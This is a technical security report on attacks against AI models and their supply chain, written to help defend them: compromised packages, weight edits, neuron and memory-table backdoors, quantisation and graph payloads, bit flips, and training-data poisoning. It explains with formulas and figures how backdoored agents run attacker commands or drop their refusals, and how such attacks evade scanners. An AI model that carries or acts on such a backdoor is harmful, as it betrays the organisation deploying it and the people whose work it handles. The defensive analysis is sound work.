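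The malicious program ran when a user's code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not import by default. It collected the username, environment variables (where developers often keep passwords), login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent this data out as encrypted DNS queries. DNS is the service that turns website names into network addresses, and firewalls often let its traffic through.

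PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December. It withdrew the affected builds, renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. According to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, the uploader later said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Victims had no good way to check this and would have been wise to replace every key on the machine.

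Ordinary protections would have been enough here. An organisation that listed the exact version of each package it would accept, a practice called dependency pinning, would have rejected the impostor if the list also included the package's hash. A firewall that forced all DNS queries through the organisation's own server could have blocked the program's direct connection. A rule against test builds on working servers would also have helped, since the stable release of PyTorch was unaffected.

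### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call many companies' models in one common format. Servers that run it often hold the keys to accounts with all those companies, which makes the servers attractive to thieves. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026.

On 24 March, malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner used in the project's build process. Stolen credentials apparently let the attackers upload packages directly to PyPI. The first version ran its malware only when a program imported the package. Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) points out that installing the second version was enough, because it added a file that Python reads whenever it starts.

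The attackers were exposed because a mistake in their malware made it keep launching copies of itself until it crashed a researcher's machine, according to a timeline from the security firm Integrity360. In that timeline, PyPI quarantined the project at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first upload, while LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. The longer window is the safer assumption, because LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check. Users of the project's official Docker image (a ready-made bundle of software) were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies to fixed versions.

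The October attack was harder to avoid. According to Wang (2026), *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the company accidentally published a file containing a master key in May. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to reach an internal tool and took a token that gave full control of the company's code repositories, then collected tokens belonging to two engineers.

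Releases normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week, so the attacker could start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another. The company's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malware on 21 October, so it would have passed a signature check. Wang concedes that even if the approval rule had not been relaxed, the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it.

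LiteLLM's staff noticed the malicious package after about 80 minutes and had it removed from PyPI within another half an hour. By then it had been downloaded about 49,000 times, according to a Wiz figure reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

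This time the official Docker images were infected too. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the attack, says the affected tags included ones such as "latest", which always point to the newest release. It adds that the separate registry for enterprise customers was not affected. Users who had pinned an earlier version were also safe.

The malware ran every time Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides ways to detect it. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the package with the public source code, which doesn't require running it, and found an extra line in a build file that made the packaging tool include a folder absent from the source. LiteLLM had made the same kind of comparison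 after the March attack to confirm that its older releases were clean.

| Incident | What would probably have protected the agency | What exposed or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Pinning by hash, or DNS only through its own server | PyTorch learned of it after five days |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Pinned versions, or an approved list of outbound destinations | A bug in the malware; pinning protected official Docker users |
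| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The same, or comparing the package with its source | Staff noticed after about 80 minutes |
| Fake Llama model, November 2026 | Refusing publishers' code, or loading on an isolated machine | JFrog's investigation; Hugging Face disabled the account's repositories |
| Mir2k models, November 2026 | Reading the template and checking the file's length | Düzgün's scan |

An approved list of outbound destinations would have blocked the unfamiliar addresses to which both malicious LiteLLM versions sent stolen data, although the malware would still have run. Pinning is stronger because it keeps the malware from being installed. But it conflicts with prompt patching, and an organisation that installs every update immediately will sometimes install a malicious one. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, but it also leaves known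 flaws open for a day longer.

### What a clean scan establishes

Malware scanners mostly look for patterns from known malicious programs, and scanners for pickle files also look for calls to dangerous functions. Both methods work only if someone has already listed the right patterns or functions. The Mir2k attacker avoided pattern matching in the second model by compressing the hidden program, and Düzgün warns that antivirus engines do not detect the compressed version. In the first model, the attacker put half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss the program.

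Checking the file's structure works better against this trick. A GGUF header gives the position and size of every matrix, so a scanner can calculate where the weights should end:

end of weights = start of data + max(positionᵢ + sizeᵢ).

Any unexplained bytes after that point are suspicious, whatever they contain. Düzgün offers a free tool that looks for such bytes and for malicious templates, and can rebuild the file without them. This check would not find a program hidden in the weights themselves. Düzgün cites a 2021 study, *EvilModel*, that hid malware in the least significant bits of the weights. Such a program still needs other code to extract and run it.

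These reports give examples of misses, but none measures how often scanners fail. Measuring that rate would require a large set of malicious models that the scanners' makers had not already seen.

Suppose that one downloaded model in 10,000 contains malicious code, and that a scanner catches 80 per cent of such files and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance that a file contains malicious code falls to about one in 50,000. The agency gets this useful evidence from the kind of tool it already runs on every other download.

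Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor in its weights. The scanner gives the same clean result whether or not the backdoor is there, so the chance that a model has one is still one in 10,000 after the scan. For example, training a model to file complaints about one contractor as duplicates changes the values of its weights but adds no malicious code for a scanner to find.

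## Altering the weights of a finished model

An attacker who has the finished triage assistant can sometimes make it file one contractor's complaints as duplicates without training it further. Instead of searching for suitable weights, as training does, the attacker calculates which weights to change and writes in the new values. The attacker can do this at any point between the publisher's last training step and the computation that routes a letter, and the timing determines which protection would detect the change.

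### How an edit can change one behaviour

Inside the model, a list of numbers x represents the text so far, and a weight matrix W turns it into another list, Wx. The simplest targeted edit adds the product of two vectors, p and q:

W′ = W + pqᵀ, so that W′x = Wx + (q · x)p.

The product q · x measures how strongly x points in the direction q. When it is large, the edit adds a large multiple of p, which pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen output. When x is at right angles to q, the product is zero and the edited matrix gives exactly the same result as the original.

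Most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so an unrelated input would receive less than 2 per cent of the effect. Benchmark scores can therefore stay almost the same after an edit if none of the test questions points along q. Representations inside a real model are not random, however, so a careful attacker has to choose q with that in mind.

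In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), a method for altering a finished model's weights. The company Mithril Security later used rank-one editing to make an open model, GPT-J-6B, state a chosen falsehood, and uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face. It performed normally on standard benchmarks, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues recount in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026).

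The formula has the same form as the agency's adapter, W + BA, with one column in B and one row in A. An attacker could therefore deliver the edit as an adapter, and the publisher's 16 GB file would still match its hash.

Smith and Ingram warn that an intruder could tamper with a model's parameters. They cite 2023 work by Zehavi and colleagues, who altered the weights of a face-recognition system so that it failed only for chosen people. Such systems turn each photograph into a vector and treat two photographs as showing the same person if their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

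Suppose a model maps all of one person's photographs to vectors that lie close to the direction of a unit vector e. Replacing the model's last matrix W with (I − eeᵀ)W removes that direction from every output. What remains of that person's vectors is mostly noise, so two photographs of them no longer match. In a space of 512 dimensions, a vector in a random direction loses on average only 1/512 of its squared length, so the system still recognises almost everyone else.

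### Backdooring an agent with seven neurons

Zeng and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, wanted to know how few weights an attacker must change to control an AI agent. Their method, Lazarus, rewrites a handful of neurons in the model's last feed-forward block. Each neuron in such a block computes a single number from the current representation h and uses it to scale a fixed vector. The block adds up the results:

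output = Σ aₙ(h)dₙ, where aₙ(h) = silu(gₙ · h) × (uₙ · h).

The vector dₙ determines what neuron n contributes, and gₙ and uₙ determine when it contributes. The silu function returns almost zero for large negative numbers and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so gₙ acts as a gate.

Some neurons have almost no effect on a model's output when it processes ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues found these dormant neurons by switching off groups of neurons and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In two of the three models they studied, they could switch off 128 neurons at once with hardly any effect.

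They then assigned each chosen neuron one token of the attacker's command. A neuron's gate opens only when the trigger is present and the model has already written the preceding tokens. The first neuron forces the first token, which helps open the second neuron's gate, and so on to the end of the command. A command of P tokens therefore needs about P neurons.

Zeng and colleagues prove that P neurons suffice under certain conditions, mainly that a flat boundary must separate the representation at each step of the command from the representations at the other steps and on ordinary text. In their tests, simple linear classifiers could often distinguish triggered contexts from ordinary ones. This makes it plausible that such a boundary exists in real models, but does not guarantee one for every trigger.

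The attacker can calculate the new values directly, but the calculated edits sometimes disturbed ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues measured the disturbance with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. When the triggers were in tool output or the agent's own text, the calculated edit to Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for agents, produced an average divergence of 2.8. Training only the edited neurons for a few hundred steps reduced it to 0.002.

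The next table gives results for the refined edits with the same kind of trigger. The test command was harmless and only printed a marker.

| Model | Edited neurons | Example sessions used | Triggered sessions with the full command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

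The method also worked on a third model, Gemma-4-31B. Success rates for Qwen and Gemma ranged from 51 to 99.5 per cent across setups, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

The command never appeared in the trigger-free sessions that Zeng and colleagues scored. Nemotron had 2,169 such sessions, so its true rate could still be as high as about 3/2,169, or 0.14 per cent. The Hacker News reports that when the researchers let Nemotron write freely, the command did appear in 0.14 per cent of trigger-free sessions in one setup. If a backdoor in the triage assistant misfired at that rate, an agency with 2,000 letters a day would see about three unexplained errors daily. Staff might notice them or mistake them for ordinary errors.

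Benchmark scores gave little indication that the model had been edited. The original Qwen model solved 61.7 per cent of the problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the two edited versions solved 57.5 and 60.4 per cent. On the 2026 problems, the original solved 65.8 per cent and the edited versions solved 65.4 and 65.8 per cent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37. Each model had one attempt per task, so chance could easily account for a difference of four tasks.

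These success rates mostly measure the model's predictions on recorded sessions. Zeng and colleagues say that letting triggered models act freely in tests would help show whether the results extend to complete attacks. The Hacker News describes one such run, from a researcher's walkthrough. A Nemotron model with 10 edited neurons worked normally on a faulty web server for three turns. When the server returned a connection error, the model issued a command to download a script, which then ran with full privileges inside the test container.

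An attacker also has to know the victim's software, because an agent's command runs only if it is in the format that software expects. Zeng and colleagues trained one edit on 15 formats and tested it on three real agent programs. The edited model predicted the exact action in 26 and 75 per cent of cases for the two programs whose formats were in the training data, and in 40 per cent for the third. Each of the 15 formats had only 36 or 37 triggered training examples, so an attacker who collected more might do better than these figures suggest.

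In an attack on the triage assistant, the attacker's command would have to be part of a ticket. If tickets have a status field, a few neurons are enough to make the assistant write "duplicate" there when a letter names the contractor. An employee who knows the ticket format is better placed to do this than a stranger who publishes an altered model.

The attacker needs write access to the model before the agency deploys it or when the agency next updates it. An insider has that access, and so might someone with a stolen account or control of the build process. Microsoft says it has seen no attacker use the technique. But finding it did not require an expert, since the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea autonomously in February 2026.

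The edit changes 21 vectors across seven neurons. If each vector has 4,096 entries, that is about 86,000 numbers, or roughly 170 kilobytes of a 16 GB file. Comparing the file's hash with one recorded before the edit reveals the change, which a malware scan would miss. Access control stops an outsider but not the employee whose job is to upload new models.

Hashes are less useful when the agency starts from a modified copy. A legitimately fine-tuned model doesn't match the original's hash either, so the agency can't tell from a mismatch who changed what. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing the weights themselves with those of the declared original, as Pogorelec reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Fine-tuning usually changes many weights, whereas implanting neurons greatly changes a few vectors. The comparison requires a trustworthy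 original, and an attacker who knows about it may try to spread the changes more widely.

### Edits confined to a model's memory tables

Some recent models store part of what they have learned in large lookup tables. The model uses the last few tokens of text to look up numbers in these tables, and a gate controls how much of the result enters the main calculation. The tables add capacity without much extra computing, but they also give an attacker another set of weights to alter.

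In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, planted backdoors by changing only this memory system. Unlike the calculated version of Lazarus, their attack requires training, but only of the table entries or the "fusion" weights that process what the model fetches.

They first used a small model with 14.2 million weights, which they had built to choose between five tools. When the input contained the trigger, the model made the attacker's choice 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent on matching inputs without it. Closing the memory gates over the trigger reduced the attack's success to 0.3 per cent, although the rest of the network still received the trigger. Copying the altered memory's outputs into a clean model produced the same 96.6 per cent success rate. Together, these two experiments are good evidence that this backdoor acted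 only through the memory.

The larger test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights. Fogel and colleagues changed 32.8 million of them, or 0.019 per cent, to make the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

| Version of the model | Trigger in the request | Complied: HarmBench (115 requests) | Complied: AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.7% | 0% |
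| Original | Yes | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered | No | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered | Yes | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The second row shows that the trigger phrase alone does not defeat the model's refusals. The backdoor's success rates are well below those for Nemotron, but a backdoor that works half the time is still useful to an attacker who can send a second letter. The altered model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original.

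The agency's hash check can detect changes only in the files on its hash list. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stores its memory weights in the same set of files as the rest of the model. Other designs could distribute the memory separately, and an attacker could then replace it while the main file still matched its hash. Checking only the memory table would also miss some attacks, because the attack on Qwen changed only fusion weights.

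Fogel and colleagues built a tool that checks the model's files against a list signed by the publisher before loading them. The tool accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. But like any signature check, it would accept a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

### Changes after the check

Suppose the agency's integrity tool hashes the weights file at 8:00 and finds a match. At 8:01 the runtime copies the weights into the accelerator's memory, and the chip uses that copy for every letter that day. If someone alters the copy at 8:05, the file on disk stays the same, so a second check at noon will also find a match. Both results are correct for the file, but they don't show whether the copy used to route the mail has been altered.

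Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrated such a change in *Hands Off*, using a small model they had built to answer a handful of questions. A malicious Python library waited until the program had prepared the model for use, then applied a rank-one edit in the graphics processor's memory. The attack fundamentally changed the model's answer about the Moon landing, although the model file was the same. The edit opened no files and sent the graphics processor only the kind of request that programs normally send, so tools that watch files, processes and network traffic had nothing unusual to report.

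Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, a company that sells monitoring for these processors, and they overstate the case when they write that there is "nothing to scan". The altered weights leave no trace on disk, but the library would probably be a file among the Python packages on the agency's server, where a pinned list of dependencies or a hash check that covers libraries could expose it. The attacks on LiteLLM show that malicious packages get through. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite another case from April 2026, in which two versions of the `lightning` package ran a password stealer as soon as a program imported them. Code with that much access could have altered a model's weights instead.

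Restarting the server complicates an investigation because it erases the altered copy and loads clean weights, which the library then alters too. An investigator who checks only the weights file against its approved hash will find nothing wrong, even if the assistant keeps misrouting letters.

The agency could try to hash the copy of the weights in the accelerator's memory. But the runtime may rearrange or convert the weights as it loads them, so the agency would need a reference hash for that exact form. The check is also unreliable if it runs inside the compromised program, because the malicious library can return the original weights when the checking code tries to read them. A trustworthy reading would have to come from outside that program.

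### Bit flips

Physical interference can also change weights in memory. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads some rows so quickly that charge leaks in a neighbouring row and flips a bit there. The program never writes to that row and may not have permission to. The 2025 GPUHammer attack flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card to severely reduce the accuracy of image-recognition models.

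Flipping a single bit can matter because of how computers store fractions. Half precision, a common 16-bit format, uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the digits. Flipping the lowest digit bit changes a typical weight by less than 0.1 per cent, but flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. Calculations that use that weight can then produce numbers large enough to swamp the results of the others.

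The attacker has to run a program on the same card. If the agency's card runs only the triage assistant, anyone who can run another program on it already has access to the server and has easier options. The risk is greater where a cloud provider lets several customers share a card.

An 8-billion-weight model at this precision has 128 billion bits, and an attacker can flip only the few that happen to be in vulnerable cells. Bit flips are therefore better suited to sabotage than to a precise backdoor, but the damage may still be hard to recognise. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes bit flips as one way to slow a model down, for example by interfering with the token that ends its output. If an assistant fails to stop writing one letter, it delays the letters waiting after it. Some attacks on speed leave the answers unchanged, so the agency needs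 to record response times as well as accuracy.

Memory error correction directly protects against flipped bits. The hardware stores a few extra check bits with each small block of data and recalculates them when it reads the block. Common versions correct one flipped bit per block and detect two, but three or more may go undetected. Some graphics cards lack the feature, and on others an administrator has to switch it on.

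Error-correcting memory does not protect against a malicious library, because when software writes a new weight in the normal way, the hardware calculates new check bits to match.

### Models that change when someone converts them

Shrinking the assistant's weights from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the model from 16 GB to about 4 GB. This kind of conversion, called quantisation, divides each weight w by a step size s and rounds to the nearest whole number:

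k = round(w/s).

The runtime later uses s × k in place of w. With a step of 0.1, the weights 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34 all become 3, which the runtime treats as 0.3.

An attacker can exploit the rounding. They first make a model that misbehaves and work out the range of values for each weight that would round to the same number. Then they train the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. Anyone who tests that model finds nothing wrong. Conversion rounds away the adjustments that made it behave, which leaves the model the attacker started with.

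A coarser conversion gives the attacker more room to alter the weights. If the weights run from −1 to 1, an 8-bit conversion has 256 levels about 0.008 apart, while a 4-bit conversion has 16 levels about 0.13 apart. Practical methods set the spacing separately for each small group of weights, so the ranges differ, but the same principle applies.

Smith and Ingram cite Egashira and colleagues (2024) for this attack on language models, along with earlier work on object detection. They describe the side effects of conversion as the trigger. The agency's own staff therefore activate the behaviour when they convert the model, and the attacker doesn't have to send the agency anything after publishing it.

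Suppose the agency tests the 16 GB model in March and converts it in May. The original file still matches the publisher's hash and has a valid signature. The access log shows an authorised employee doing assigned work, and the malware scanner finds no code. No file was altered without permission, but the agency now routes its mail with different weights from the ones it tested in March.

The remedy is to convert the model first, then test and approve the converted file. This works well against behaviour that appears in every letter, but an attacker could combine this trick with a backdoor that stays dormant during those tests.

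Many people download a smaller copy of a model that a stranger has converted. Zeng and colleagues note that agents often run on such copies, or on fine-tuned or merged versions, instead of the original release. The agency can check a converted copy by repeating the conversion from the publisher's file with the same tool and settings. If the process is repeatable and the results match, the stranger did not alter the model. The publisher could still have prepared the original to misbehave after conversion.

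### Payloads in compiled models

Models for phones, cameras and similar devices often come as a package containing the weights and a computational graph, which lists the operations the device performs and their order. A graph can contain comparisons and switches, so an attacker can add a backdoor to it while barely changing the weights. An early attack of this kind, DeepPayload, inserted a small trigger detector and a switch into compiled models, including some from phone apps. When the detector recognises its trigger, the switch replaces the model's normal output with one the attacker chose.

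In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) applied the idea to language models by adding operations that detect a trigger phrase in the user's prompt and then suppress the model's refusals. They also disguised these operations to resemble standard parts of a model. In tests on Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, more than 60 per cent of malicious requests succeeded once the backdoor was active. A graph is easier to inspect than a matrix, because an engineer can list its operations and compare them with those in the publisher's version. Without that version, the engineer has to recognise the disguised operations by examining the graph itself.

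If the agency gave its field inspectors a phone app with a small version of the assistant, the server's protections would not cover the copies on their phones. Anyone who has the phone can take the app apart. Phones normally check an app's signature at installation, which makes it harder to distribute an altered version. But an app may download its model later, and the signature does not cover that file, so it goes unchecked unless the developers add their own check.

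Research on protecting these models has concentrated on theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on models that run on users' devices. About half of the defences dealt with attacks on intellectual property, such as copying a model, but only about a quarter of the attack papers did. Some kinds of attack had no defence paper. A buyer should therefore ask whether a product that "protects" a model on a phone prevents people from changing the model or only from copying it.

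The table below assumes that each protection works properly and that the agency has included the AI files in it.

| Route | File-integrity check | Access control | Malware detection | Memory error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to stored weights after approval | Detects it | Stops outsiders, but not authorised staff | No | No |
| Edit before the agency downloads the model | Only if the file should match a trusted publisher's hash | No | No | No |
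| Malicious library alters weights in memory | May detect the library, but not the edit | Limits who can install libraries | May recognise the library | No |
| Bit flips in accelerator memory | No | Limits who can run programs on the card | May recognise the attack program | Corrects or detects most |
| Model built to misbehave after conversion | No | No | No | No |
| Operations added to a compiled model | Detects changes after approval on devices it covers | Weak once the attacker has the device | Unlikely | No |

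## Corrupting the training data or the training process

When somebody edits a finished model, an untouched original usually survives somewhere, and comparing the two can expose the edit. Poisoned training data leaves no clean original to compare against, because even the first weights the publisher saves contain the planted behaviour. The attacker also never has to enter the agency's systems.

Poisoned data can reach the triage assistant at five stages, and a different set of people can write to the data at each one.

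| Stage | Who can write to the data | Enterprise protection at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who can post on a page that publishers collect | None |
| Bought or shared datasets | The seller, its contractors, and whoever controls the web addresses a dataset lists | Supplier checks and file hashes |
| Fine-tuning examples | Staff and contractors who write, label or assemble them | Access control and logging |
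| Reward signals | People who rate answers or write the tests that score them | Access control over the scoring code, but not over the ratings |
| Data gathered in use | Everyone who writes to the agency | Mail filtering, and access control on the folder where letters collect |

Outsiders have the easiest access in the first and last rows, because those stages depend on accepting text from strangers.

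### Public web text

Publishers gather most of their training text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save what they find. The volume of text once seemed to offer protection. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to plant 260 million.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The main runs used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the larger models saw far more clean text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each run at random positions.

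Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. To detect it, the researchers had each model continue unfamiliar texts with and without the trigger and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. Coherent text has a low perplexity and random tokens have a high one. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while text without the trigger stayed coherent. With 100 documents the attack failed.

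The share of poison in the largest run was tiny:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion weights × 20 tokens = 260 billion tokens in total
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

That is about one token in 620,000. The effect depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. In the 600-million-weight model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the text, more than 20 times the share, and had about the same effect.

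Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text. A plausible reason clean text doesn't cancel those updates is that it almost never contains the trigger, so training on it has little effect on how the model responds to the trigger. Still, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

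The backdoor in this experiment produced gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour to plant and would disrupt the triage assistant without favouring any contractor. Souly and colleagues did not put poisoned documents into a real web crawl, or check whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

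Souly and colleagues tested models trained on at most about 40 tokens per weight, while an 8-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens has 1,250 tokens per weight. The number of documents needed may well stay constant at that ratio, but 250 is not a measured figure for the agency's model.

Dilution still protects against sabotage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures how much a model's general quality falls when a fraction ε of its training text is corrupt. The drop was roughly C·εᵃ, where C and a are constants that depend on the model and the length of training. If a were 2, halving the share of corrupt text would cut the damage to a quarter. So an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to increase the amount of corrupt text in proportion to the dataset, while an attacker who plants a backdoor may not need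 to.

### From gibberish to commands

For an organisation that runs agents, the more pressing question is whether web text can plant an action. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The planted action was to download and run a script from the attacker's address, and the attacker could rewrite the script at any time.

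Most earlier work used imitation conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger. Hu and colleagues got much better results from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix that mentions that a certain folder now requires that command.

One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on some victims' machines. With it, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The other trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put where the agent reads it, and it worked on 10.5 per cent of prompts. Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds produces high figures, because a command that appears in 1 per cent of attempts will appear at least once in 32 attempts about 27 per cent of the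 time. The measure is still fair, since a deployed agent encounters its trigger repeatedly.

The 0.1 per cent share amounts to some 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. They did not test the file-path trigger at that level. The 2,500 documents hold about as much text as the 250 longer ones in the gibberish experiment, so a few hundred thousand tokens were enough to produce gibberish reliably but rarely produced a working command.

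For the triage assistant, the obvious counterpart of the file path is a contractor's name. Complaints about the contractor would contain this trigger, so the attacker would not need to insert it.

### Getting poison into a crawl

All of these experiments assume that the documents reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would do so. They worked on saved copies of pages, to avoid harming real sites. Of 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, 3.4 per cent had comments. When the researchers replaced some of those comments with short planted ones, 71.9 per cent came through the step that extracts plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed a standard set of filters:

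0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

At that rate, an attacker who chose pages at random would need to try about 190,000 of them to plant 250 documents. An attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300. Planting 500,000 documents by targeting only those pages would take more than 12 million comments.

These sums combine two studies that aren't fully comparable. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment ran to 1,680 tokens, much of it nonsense. Some publishers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. Planting comments therefore suits propaganda better than it suits the gibberish attack, which is the attack the figure of 250 comes from.

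They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models picked up the preference. Later training on clean conversations weakened it, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15 per cent. In the command-line experiment, by contrast, larger models were more dangerous. The results may differ because ordinary conversations give a model plenty of practice at comparing companies but none at responding to a trigger. Neither trend reliably predicts how a model of 8 billion weights would behave.

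### The DeepSeek R1 case

A confirmed attack on a commercial model would be stronger evidence than any of this. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, an open-weight Chinese model, and that users could then get around its safety rules. They state this as fact and offer it as proof that such attacks are already happening, but their source is a post that Pliny co-wrote.

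The claim is that R1 learned from the planted text to misbehave when it is given certain phrases. An outsider can demonstrate the misbehavior, but it is harder to show that the planted text caused it, because DeepSeek has not published the training data and nobody outside the company can check whether it included the repositories. R1 might instead have retrieved them through a web search during the conversation, which would be prompt injection. Or it might have complied with a manipulative prompt that was absent from its training data, as many models do.

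Anyone can download R1's weights, so a researcher could test this by running the model offline and comparing phrases that occur only in the planted text with similar phrases invented afterwards. If only the planted phrases worked, training would be the likely cause. Without such a comparison, the case is plausible but unproven, and it is weak evidence that poisoning has already succeeded in the wild.

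### Bought and shared datasets

Many developers start from a dataset that somebody else has made. The agency can check the supplier and hash the files on arrival, but these checks are not enough when the dataset is a list of web addresses. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, is such a list, and each user downloads the images from the listed sites. If a site's owner lets the domain name lapse, an attacker can buy it and serve different images at the old addresses. The list has not changed, so its hash still matches. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M by buying lapsed domains, some 40,000 images, at about $60. Including a hash for each image in the list would expose the substitution, but it would also mean rejecting every image that a site has harmlessly resized.

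Reference works have a similar weakness. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia. Volunteers would soon undo most such edits, but a copy made before then would still contain them.

Developers also share checkpoints, which are saved weights that others use as a starting point. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft analysis of 12 November (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A poisoned checkpoint is worse for the recipient, who can at least read a dataset but receives a checkpoint after it has been trained. The agency has this problem because its adapter sits on top of weights that the publisher trained.

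### Fine-tuning examples

The agency's access controls and logs first apply when it fine-tunes the model. Clerks wrote the tickets used to train the adapter, and a few staff members assembled the files. A dishonest clerk could write false tickets without any extra permissions.

Fine-tuning uses far less data than the publisher's training, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported that about 100 poisoned examples could make a model misjudge the tone of texts containing a chosen phrase, and that a model with 3 billion weights made this mistake more than twice as often as one with 770 million.

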